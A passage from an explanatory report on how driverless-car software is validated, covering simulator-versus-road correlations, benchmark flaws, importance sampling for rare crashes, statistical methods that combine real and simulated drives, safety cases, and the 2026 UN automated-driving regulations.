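A company can also compare whole software versions instead of individual events. Xiaomi tested six versions in its world model and in real vehicles, and measured hazardous lane changes and late braking. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, the versions ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real-vehicle tests. The correlations between simulated and real results were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking.

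A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the results fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The report does not explain the minus signs, but they would make sense if one test used a score that rises as driving improves and the other counted failures. If the explanation is something like this, the relationship is strong in both cases.

However, six versions is a very small sample. Ignoring the sign, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. The data therefore barely exclude a correlation of zero and are compatible with a weak one. The calculation also treats the versions as independent, although each may well have been developed from the one before.

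Even a crude simulator could rank the six versions correctly if each release was clearly better than the last. Ranking two nearly equal versions is much harder, and so is noticing that a new release brakes earlier but has become worse at merging. Engineers face these problems when they consider a routine update. Xiaomi gives neither the number of tests nor the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how different the six versions were.

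The result also covers only two kinds of failure, which Xiaomi presents as examples. Both can occur in everyday traffic, where the world model has plenty of training data. A good result for late braking behind ordinary cars is weak evidence that the simulator can predict how the software will handle floods or people running out from behind vans. The result is still more useful than another measure of image quality, because it compares how software performed in a world model with how it performed in real vehicles. It supports using the simulator to choose promising versions of the software for further testing, but not to approve one for driverless use.

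### How far benchmark scores carry over

Most academic researchers have no test fleet, so they rely on public benchmarks. Some of these are quick, such as the first version of NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan. If a quick test predicted the results of a slower closed-loop test such as Bench2Drive, researchers could save much computing time.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 systems and found eight with complete scores on both benchmarks. They calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the systems in exactly the same order:

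| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The overall score predicted well, but an older measure, the distance between the software's planned path and the human driver's, had a correlation of only −0.36 across seven systems. A smaller distance is better, so a good predictor would have a correlation close to −1.

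NAVSIM's collision scores predict closed-loop driving poorly, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to measure. Bench2Drive also penalizes slow driving. A system called SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and came third overall, but it fell to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which does little harm in NAVSIM's four-second simulations but can make a car miss a green light and run out of time on a longer route.

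The correlation of 0.90 also depends on including some weak systems. UniAD, from 2023, came last on both benchmarks, and two other systems came sixth and seventh on both. Among the four systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. NAVSIM is therefore better at separating poor systems from good ones than at ranking the best ones. It may also fail to predict results in other simulators, as DrivoR's poor score in AlpaSim suggests.

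Researchers also can't assume that the slower benchmark is correct. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, who found that Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded standing still, also found a more serious fault in its steering. The default controller sometimes steers toward the next point on the route instead of following the model's planned path. In some scenarios, it does this in more than half of all frames.

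They turned this feature off and retested two models on ten routes. They also tested a program that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 meters per second and steered toward the next route point.

| System | Driving score with default controller | With the model's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | Not applicable |

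Under the default rules, the controller did much of UniAD's steering, which made UniAD look as good as VAD, a model that hardly needed the help. Neither did much better than a program that can't detect other cars. The fault could also have hidden dangerous behavior, because a controller that steers toward the route can correct a model that is drifting out of its lane. It can also spoil a good maneuver by turning the car back toward an obstacle that the model was steering around.

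The researchers also found that the directions given to the models differed between training and the benchmark. In training, the next route point was typically about 5 meters ahead, but in the benchmark it was typically about 65 meters ahead for UniAD. Moving the points closer raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32, so some of what looked like bad driving was a response to unfamiliar directions.

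These faults do not overturn the comparison with NAVSIM. On the full set of 220 routes, UniAD scored 37.58 after both corrections, which would still put it last of the eight systems. But the faults affect only some models, so they can change the order of others. When two benchmarks correlate highly, the first may only be predicting the quirks of the second. Neither benchmark includes a real drive, so even a perfect correlation between them would not show that a better score means a safer car.

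### Ranking versions and predicting a crash rate

A simulator can be good enough to compare versions of the software and still be badly wrong about how often any of them fails. Suppose three versions have these failure rates per 10,000 km:

| Version | In simulation | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

The simulator ranks all three correctly, and the correlation is 1, but it reports only a fifth of the real failures. So a correlation like Xiaomi's can't show that a simulated failure rate is accurate.

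Engineers can correct the simulated failure rate by multiplying it by five only if the next version has the same mix of failures. Suppose version C's ten failures on the road consist of two bad planning decisions, which the simulator reproduces, and eight cases of low sun blinding a camera, which it doesn't. The engineers halve the planning failures in version D. The simulated rate falls from 2 to 1, so they expect 5 failures on the road. The cars have 9, because low sun still blinds the camera eight times. The simulation correctly ranks D above C, but it shows a 50% drop in failures when the drop on the road is only 10%.

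Comparing two versions of the driving software is easier than predicting how either will perform on the road, because some simulator errors affect both versions equally. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, both versions will stop a little too soon, and the better one will probably still score higher. This advantage disappears if one version relies more than the other on whatever the simulator gets wrong. A version that brakes late and hard will benefit more from the unrealistic brakes than one that slows down early, so the more dangerous version may score higher.

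An absolute crash rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs on real roads. Statistical methods such as Sim2Val can correct simulated estimates using matched real measurements, and regulators have procedures to decide whether a simulator is credible enough. Both need real data, but very little exists for crashes.

Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a new release would have about seven in 10 million miles. With seven crashes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.28 to 1.44 per million miles, so even after 10 million miles, Waymo could not rule out a simulator's prediction of half or double the true rate.

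## How can simulated tests be turned into an estimate of crash risk?

Dangerous encounters are far more common in a scenario library like Waymo's than on real roads, so the share of its scenarios that end in a crash is not a crash rate. To estimate a crash rate, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic until enough crashes occur, or simulate mostly dangerous encounters and then correct for how rare those encounters are on real roads.

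### Plain random sampling

In plain random sampling, the simulator draws each kind of encounter as often as it occurs on the road. The estimated crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of runs. If the car crashes with probability ε per encounter and the simulator runs n encounters, the standard error, as a fraction of the crash rate, is

√((1 − ε) / (nε)) ≈ 1 / √(nε)

On average, n runs with crash probability ε produce nε crashes, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of crashes grows. The Stanford statistician Art Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo* that getting the standard error down to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 crashes, or 100/ε runs. If the car crashes once in a million encounters, that is about 100 million runs.

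At 20 seconds each, 100 million encounters amount to 63 years of driving. A thousand simulators running in real time would take 23 days to complete them, which is slow for a company that updates its software often. Testing a car ten times as safe would take ten times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the car crashes in one of every 100 very close cut-ins but never in the others. It therefore crashes once per million cut-ins. If engineers simulate only the very close ones, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 crashes. Very close cut-ins make up all the tests but only 1/10,000 of real cut-ins, so each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is (100 / 10,000) × (1 / 10,000), or one in a million. This method takes 10,000 runs instead of 100 million, and the standard error is still about 10%.

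This method is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x on real roads, q(x) its probability in the tests, and C(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash rate unchanged:

crash rate = Σ C(x) p(x) = Σ C(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second sum is an average over encounters that the simulator draws with probability q(x), so engineers can estimate it from n such runs:

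estimate = (1/n) × [C(x₁) w(x₁) + … + C(x_n) w(x_n)], where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

In practice, C for a single run is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. If every encounter in which the car might crash has some chance of being tested, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions.

In theory, the best choice of q makes every run a crash and gives every crash the same weight, so one run is enough to find the exact crash rate. Owen calls this choice perfect but unattainable, since engineers would already have to know the crash rate to make it. They can approach it by favoring encounters that are likely to end in a crash and reasonably common on real roads.

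### How poor weights ruin an estimate

In the cut-in example, the engineers knew which kinds of cut-in led to crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in per million because low sun occasionally hides the other vehicle, which raises the true rate to about two per million. The engineers think ordinary cut-ins are harmless, so they give them only 0.1% of the runs.

In 10,000 runs, the simulator draws about ten ordinary cut-ins, and almost certainly none of them ends in a crash. The engineers then estimate about one crash per million cut-ins, which is half the true rate, and the standard error of only 10% makes the estimate look reliable. An ordinary cut-in would end in a crash in only about one of every 100,000 repetitions of the study. That crash would have a weight of about 1,000 and would raise the estimate to one crash in every ten cut-ins. These rare, huge overestimates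 balance the underestimates, so the estimate is unbiased, but nearly every team that used this method would conclude that the car was twice as safe as it is.

Engineers can detect some problems of this kind by calculating the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the actual number of runs when all the weights are equal, and it is far smaller when they are very unequal. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. When Owen made every task four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 runs carried 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and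 the variance (the square of the standard error) was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling.

The effective sample size can't reveal a failure that the tests never reached. One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary traffic. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected crash distorts the estimate much less. But a thousand ordinary cut-ins will still usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million cut-ins.

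Automating the choice of tests can make the problem worse. Owen describes a program that repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the failures it has found. With two equally likely kinds of failure, the program concentrated on one and estimated about half the true probability of failure. A program that finds crashes when another vehicle cuts in may likewise stop testing for crashes at red lights.

Long drives are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision by every road user. With 100 such decisions, the weight is about 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few road users. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for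 Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) adds that importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023), Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan found a way to apply importance sampling to longer drives. They first built simulated traffic from large sets of recorded driving. Every 0.1 seconds, each simulated driver chooses among 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The recordings determine how likely each action is.

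The researchers then changed as little of this traffic as possible. At most moments, all the drivers behave naturally. When a crash could happen soon, the program picks the most threatening vehicle, and a neural network sets the probability that it will make a dangerous move. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in with probability 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, the program multiplies the weight of the run by 1/1,000. If not, it multiplies the weight by about 1.11. The other drivers keep their natural probabilities and don't affect the weight, so the weight is a product of far fewer factors than if the program altered everyone's behavior.

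The network learns by trial and error which probabilities make the estimate most precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of making the car crash as often as possible, because nearly all of its training data came from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. "Dense" learning deletes those moments and joins the rest. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

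The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% on either side of the estimate. Each test in the first three rows is one simulated drive.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
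| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic but made testing only 2,100 times faster. Because its crashes carry unequal weights in the estimate, it takes about 290 of them to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

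The researchers also ran 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic to check the method. The weighted results matched the results of these tests for the overall crash rate, the types of crash and their severity. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but both sets of results come from the same simulator, so the comparison can't show that the simulated crash rate is right for real roads.

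The much larger speed-ups on the tracks should be treated with caution. The test car was a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, the open-source driving system, but all the other traffic was virtual. The researchers simplified the traffic models to make the tests manageable, and they sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so its cameras and lidar didn't have to detect them. The method also varied only the road layout and the behavior of other vehicles, so none of these estimates includes failures caused by fog or a dirty sensor.

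Feng and colleagues also encountered Owen's problem of missed failures. When the network learned only from tests it had chosen itself, it underestimated the crash rate because it never returned to dangerous moves it had overlooked. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move at each critical moment.

### A test for outside evaluators

Liu's group has since turned the method into a proposed test that outsiders could run without knowing how a company's software works. The test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rates each possible move by another vehicle by multiplying the probability of the move in natural traffic by the probability that it would cause a crash. Since the evaluators don't know how the driverless car will respond, they estimate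 the probability of a crash from a model of human driving. The test therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers, and may be less efficient at finding mistakes that only software makes.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a newer version of Autoware. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test track, and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have about 3 crashes per million miles.

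The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. During a left turn at an intersection, Autoware stopped for a car facing a red light because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic signals.

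A car that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, because plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. Importance sampling helps more as crashes become rarer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) measured this pattern with another learned sampling method, which was only about twice as fast as plain sampling when failures were fairly common but up to 659 times as fast when they were rare.

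### The inputs that have to come from the road

Every estimate of this kind combines how often a situation occurs, which engineers call exposure, with how often the car crashes in it. An invented example with three situations shows the calculation:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close cut-in | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
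| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| Another driver runs a red light | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.25 |

If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the total rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Running more simulations would only make the engineers more confident in the incorrect 0.25.

Exposure is hardest to measure for the rare events that matter most. Four events in 10 million miles of recordings give a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 events over that distance, so the crash estimate for that situation could be wrong by a factor of several even if the simulator were perfect. Liu and Feng warn that even a tiny absolute error matters when a behavior has a probability of around one in a million. Estimating two in a million instead of one doubles that behavior's contribution to the estimated crash rate.

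Liu and colleagues had too few crashes and near-crashes in their driving data to measure such probabilities directly, so they gave each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjusted the chances of human error until the simulated mix of crashes resembled real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. Some agreement was to be expected because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash data.

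A simulation can also match the human crash rate but get the frequency of dangerous mistakes wrong. Suppose real drivers make 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and 3% of them lead to crashes. A simulation with 200 mistakes per million miles, 1.5% of which lead to crashes, has the same crash rate of three per million miles. But a driverless car that fails to avoid 1% of other drivers' mistakes would have one crash per million miles on real roads and two in the simulation.

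Exposure depends on the car as well as the place. A car that leaves long gaps gets more cut-ins, and one that lingers in other drivers' blind spots has more vehicles move into its path. Engineers therefore can't take the frequencies directly from recordings of human drivers. They also can't use weights to recover events that their traffic model leaves out. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) explicitly states the usual assumption that the family of models engineers fit to the data contains the true pattern of traffic.

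The simulated outcomes can be just as misleading. In the table, the car crashes in 1% of the encounters with a pedestrian behind a van. If the real car would also crash in 1% of the encounters that the simulated car survives, because the simulation differs from the road, the true figure is almost 2% and the simulation misses about half of the crashes. Both Michigan studies could contain this error because they gave Autoware the positions of other vehicles directly. Liu and colleagues name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the main challenges for their test.

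### Correcting simulation with real drives

Engineers can measure the simulator's errors by driving a real car through some scenes and simulating the same scenes. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Nvidia, uses these paired results to combine a small number of real drives with many simulations. Its method adapts control variates, an established statistical technique that uses a measurement that is easy to obtain to reduce the random error in one that is harder to obtain.

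Let F be a result from a real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G the simulated result for the same scene. There are n pairs, plus k further scenes that engineers only simulate, whose results are G′. The estimate of the real average is

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k extra simulations

Suppose that in 100 real drives the closest distance averages 10.4 meters. The simulator gives an average of 10.9 meters for the same 100 scenes but 10.2 meters for 10,000 others, so the 100 scenes apparently had 0.7 meters more room than usual. With β equal to 1, the method subtracts 0.7 from 10.4 and estimates the average for real driving overall as 9.7 meters. The simulator reports distances half a meter too long, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

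The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets. The best value is

β = [k / (k + n)] × Cov(G, F) / Var(G)

where Cov(G, F) is the covariance, which measures how far the simulated and real results rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the method ignores the simulator. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (1/n) × [1 − (k / (k + n)) × ρ²] × Var(F)

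where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results. Real drives alone would give Var(F) / n, so the bracket shows how much of the variance remains. With 100 pairs and 10,000 extra simulations:

| Correlation | Variance remaining | Real drives needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 505 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 3,378 |

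A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance about fivefold, to 19% of its original value, while one of 0.5 cuts it by only a quarter. Adding simulations soon stops helping, because no number of them can cut the variance below 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation. Engineers then need a better simulator or more real drives to reduce it further.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving logs and an Nvidia simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. They had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations for curved roads.

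| Measure | Reduction in variance at intersections | On curved roads |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to another vehicle | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Distance from the center of the lane | 81.7% | 74.3% |

In the best case, combining 138 real samples with simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples would have given alone. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995 in that case, so the main limit was the number of extra simulations. With only 781 of them, even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by no more than 85%.

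Such high correlations are plausible for ordinary driving, because the same software drove the real and simulated cars and the simulated car seldom has to leave its recorded path. The correlation may well be lower in an emergency.

The method helped little in an experiment with a four-legged robot, where the simulator predicted real results poorly. The correlation between real and simulated errors in the robot's speed was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% overall, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate.

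### Using data from other places and versions

Pairs are often unavailable. A company may have thousands of results from an older version of its software or from another country, but only a few from the car it wants to assess. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such data by training a neural network, f, to predict the result of a test from a description of the scene:

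estimate = average of f over m untested scenes + average of (F − f) over the tested scenes

The network can learn from any useful data, because the second average corrects its systematic errors. The tested scenes in that average must be ones the network didn't train on, or the network's errors would look too small. Both sets of scenes must also be typical of the place where the car will drive. Data from Phoenix can improve predictions for Boston, but it can't replace a fair sample of driving in Boston.

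In one trial, researchers used American results to help assess the same driving software in Germany. They measured the distance between the software's planned position three seconds ahead and the recorded position. The estimate's variance was 15% to 20% lower than with the German results alone, which is equivalent to having 18% to 25% more tests.

Another trial used 200 test results for a new version of the software and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, so the 200 tests gave about the same precision as 325 would have without it. This would help a team that updates its software often. The trial used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving, so it doesn't establish that the method would save as many tests on the road.

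### Why the gains don't yet extend to crashes

Both of Luo's papers estimate averages. Every drive has a closest distance to another vehicle, so 138 drives provide 138 informative numbers. But a crash result is 1 if a crash happens and 0 if it doesn't. At one crash per million encounters, 138 real encounters will almost certainly give 138 zeros. The covariance with the simulated results is then also zero, which makes β zero, and the formula gives a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty.

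A car with a better average can also be more dangerous. One version of the software might keep an average of 10 meters from other vehicles but crash once in every 100,000 encounters, while another keeps an average of 9 meters and crashes once in every million. Sim2Val would correctly estimate a better average for the first version, although it crashes ten times as often. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address measuring rare, severe outcomes or testing known failures, which they describe as critical parts of validation. They leave an extension to rare outcomes for future work.

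They also assume that engineers pick the scenes at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, but companies often collect unusual or dangerous scenes on purpose. The researchers suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling and weighting the scenes accordingly. That could combine the two methods, but engineers would again need to know how common each scene is on real roads.

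With enough real crashes, the Sim2Val formula could in principle reduce the driving needed to estimate a crash rate. At Waymo's rate of about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% takes 100 crashes, or about 150 million miles. If simulated and real crashes had a correlation of 0.9, about 20 crashes in 30 million miles would be enough, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in under two months. But when crashes are rare, a correlation of 0.9 means that the simulator reproduces about nine in ten real crashes and produces no more false crashes than the number of real ones it misses. Sim2Val's results for distances between vehicles give little indication of whether any simulator can match real crashes this closely.

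Twenty crashes would also be too few to measure the correlation well. If the simulator reproduced 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it reproduces would run from 68% to 99%. If the true share were 68%, the simulations would cut the variance by less than half. A fleet as safe as the human drivers in the IIHS study would have to drive about 900 million miles to have 20 fatal crashes.

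## Who decides that the evidence is sufficient, and by what rules?

No company can collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles before its first driverless trip, so someone has to approve that trip based on tests, simulations and supervised driving. Under US federal law the company decides, while in the European Union a government authority must approve the vehicle first. In both places, developers often present their evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain (ODD).

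### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until test results can support each directly. For example, the safety case for a taxi that drives on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h might include the claim that if a pedestrian walks into its path at night, the taxi avoids a collision whenever a competent and careful driver could.

The argument is that the taxi will avoid the collision if it detects the pedestrian early enough, responds correctly and stops as quickly as planned. On a wet road, the taxi needs about 26 meters to stop if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The engineers add a margin and require detection at 35 meters.

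| Narrower claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects visible pedestrians at 35 meters or more | Road: 12,000 encounters at night with a safety driver, none detected late | Few of the pedestrians wore dark clothes in rain |
| It responds correctly after detecting them | Simulation: 20,000 runs with different walking speeds and directions | Simulated pedestrians never turn back |
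| The simulated taxi stops where the real one would | Track: 60 runs with a dummy, repeated in simulation | The track was dry |

The engineers have to address every weakness in the last column. They could wet the track and repeat the 60 runs, or exclude heavy rain at night from the ODD. They also have to show that their samples are large enough. By the failure-free formula, 12,000 encounters without a late detection show only that fewer than about one in 4,000 detections is late. A fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a night could still detect 25 of them late.

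This branch suits a modular system. With an end-to-end network, engineers might have to infer from the taxi's movements when the network detected someone. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable arguments for this kind of learned software, using the driving model SimLingo as its example.

### UL 4600

The best-known standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard lists subjects that a safety case has to cover, from sensor faults to maintenance, and a company generally has to justify leaving any of them out. It does not include a driving test or set a maximum crash rate.

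UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company. After launch, the company has to track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. If the taxis in the example detected five of their first 4,000 pedestrians late, the company would have to revise the safety case.

Such a list makes companies less likely to overlook a hazard, but it doesn't ensure that their evidence is strong. A company could address every item and still rely on a simulator whose pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. US federal law doesn't require companies to follow UL 4600.

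### Removing the safety driver

In 2020, Waymo published an account of how it judges readiness. Its engineers analyze hazards in the vehicle, the driving software and the operation of the service. They test the software on staged and simulated conflicts, run it on large amounts of logged driving, and check that support staff and procedures are ready. Managers then review the results together, and senior executives can settle disagreements.

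Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Waymo's collision-avoidance tests as an example of linking scenarios and pass criteria to a defined objective. In those tests, the software must do at least as well as NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver. Such a criterion is most useful if the company sets it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date can lower the target or explain away the failures.

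Supervised test driving rarely shows whether a car is safe enough to run without a driver. Suppose safety drivers take over 40 times in 500,000 miles, and simulation predicts that three of those cases would otherwise have become injury crashes. The estimated rate is six per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 18. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 3.8, so the car could be much safer or much more dangerous than a human driver. Managers have to combine this result with scenario tests and hazard analysis, and no formula sets the weight of each.

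Other companies can influence the decision too. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case for one route, between Dallas and Houston, and began hauling freight there with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which built the trucks, asked it to. Aurora maintained that the trucks could drive safely without that person.

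### Can developers judge their own evidence?

The developer chooses the scenarios, builds the simulator, sets the pass criteria, and profits if the car passes. Even honest engineers may look harder for evidence that the car is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

Safety cases have failed in military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had recently completed a safety case that missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had also failed to catch the poor work.

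Developers reply that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the argument. They also face many of the consequences of a crash, including lawsuits, recalls and lost permits. A written safety case is better than a general assurance that the car is safe because it gives outsiders specific claims to challenge.

Outside assessors help most if they can rerun tests themselves. Suppose a company reports that its car passed 10,000 simulated tests, and an assessor reruns 200 of them at random. If 5% of the reported passes are wrong, the assessor will almost certainly find at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, there is an 82% chance of finding none. An audit of this size can therefore catch frequent errors but will usually miss rare ones. It also can't reveal a fault in the simulator if the assessor uses the same simulator.

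### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. They contain the same technical requirements but take effect through different legal processes, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Both cover Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person, as well as systems that never do.

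Manufacturers have four main duties:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited system for identifying and controlling risks from design to retirement. An auditor might check, for example, who can stop a release and how the company handles a fault that staff report.
- **A safety case.** The manufacturer has to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
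- **Credible test environments.** The manufacturer has to show that its simulators, tracks and other test facilities are suitable for the claims they support.
- **Monitoring after deployment.** The manufacturer has to track how the cars perform and report safety problems to the authorities. The cars also have to record data about safety-related events.

The forum chose not to set one driving test that every car must pass. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's documents. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, supported this approach in its comments on the draft (AAMVA, 2026). The approach suits a technology that varies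 widely between companies, but it leaves much to the judgment of whoever reads the safety case.

A company could compare its car with a model of a human driver, like NIEON, or with human crash statistics, and the car could pass one comparison but fail the other. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would let manufacturers use either kind of approach, or several together, as long as they explain their choice. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of "safety" and "risk".

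Monitoring could give regulators warnings before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, scoring 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The recordings are of human drivers, so the measure may work less well for driverless cars, which make different mistakes.

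### The legal position

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It won't apply to countries that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date.

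UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the legal notice is the better source for Regulation 185's effective date. Once the regulation is in force, a manufacturer can get approval in one participating country and have the others recognize it.

GTR 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, none of which belongs to the 1958 agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle-safety regulator, explains that members are expected to start incorporating all or part of a GTR into their own rules. A country that concludes it can't must explain why in writing. GTR 26 therefore doesn't bind any carmaker until a country puts it into national law.

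### How a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible

The UN rules don't require a particular level of realism. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, explains that the simulator's quality has to be proportionate to the risk involved. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and so benefits from strict requirements, but describes the duties in the draft GTR in useful detail. They apply to the whole toolchain, meaning all the linked programs that produce a simulated test. For the taxi at night, the work might go like this:

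1. **State the scope and limits.** The toolchain covers lit streets, dry or wet, at up to 50 km/h. It can't reproduce fog. Negotiators added an explicit duty to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

2. **List assumptions and sources of uncertainty.** The engineers assume, for example, that dark coats reflect 5% of the light that hits them. Real coats vary, so the engineers test a range of values.

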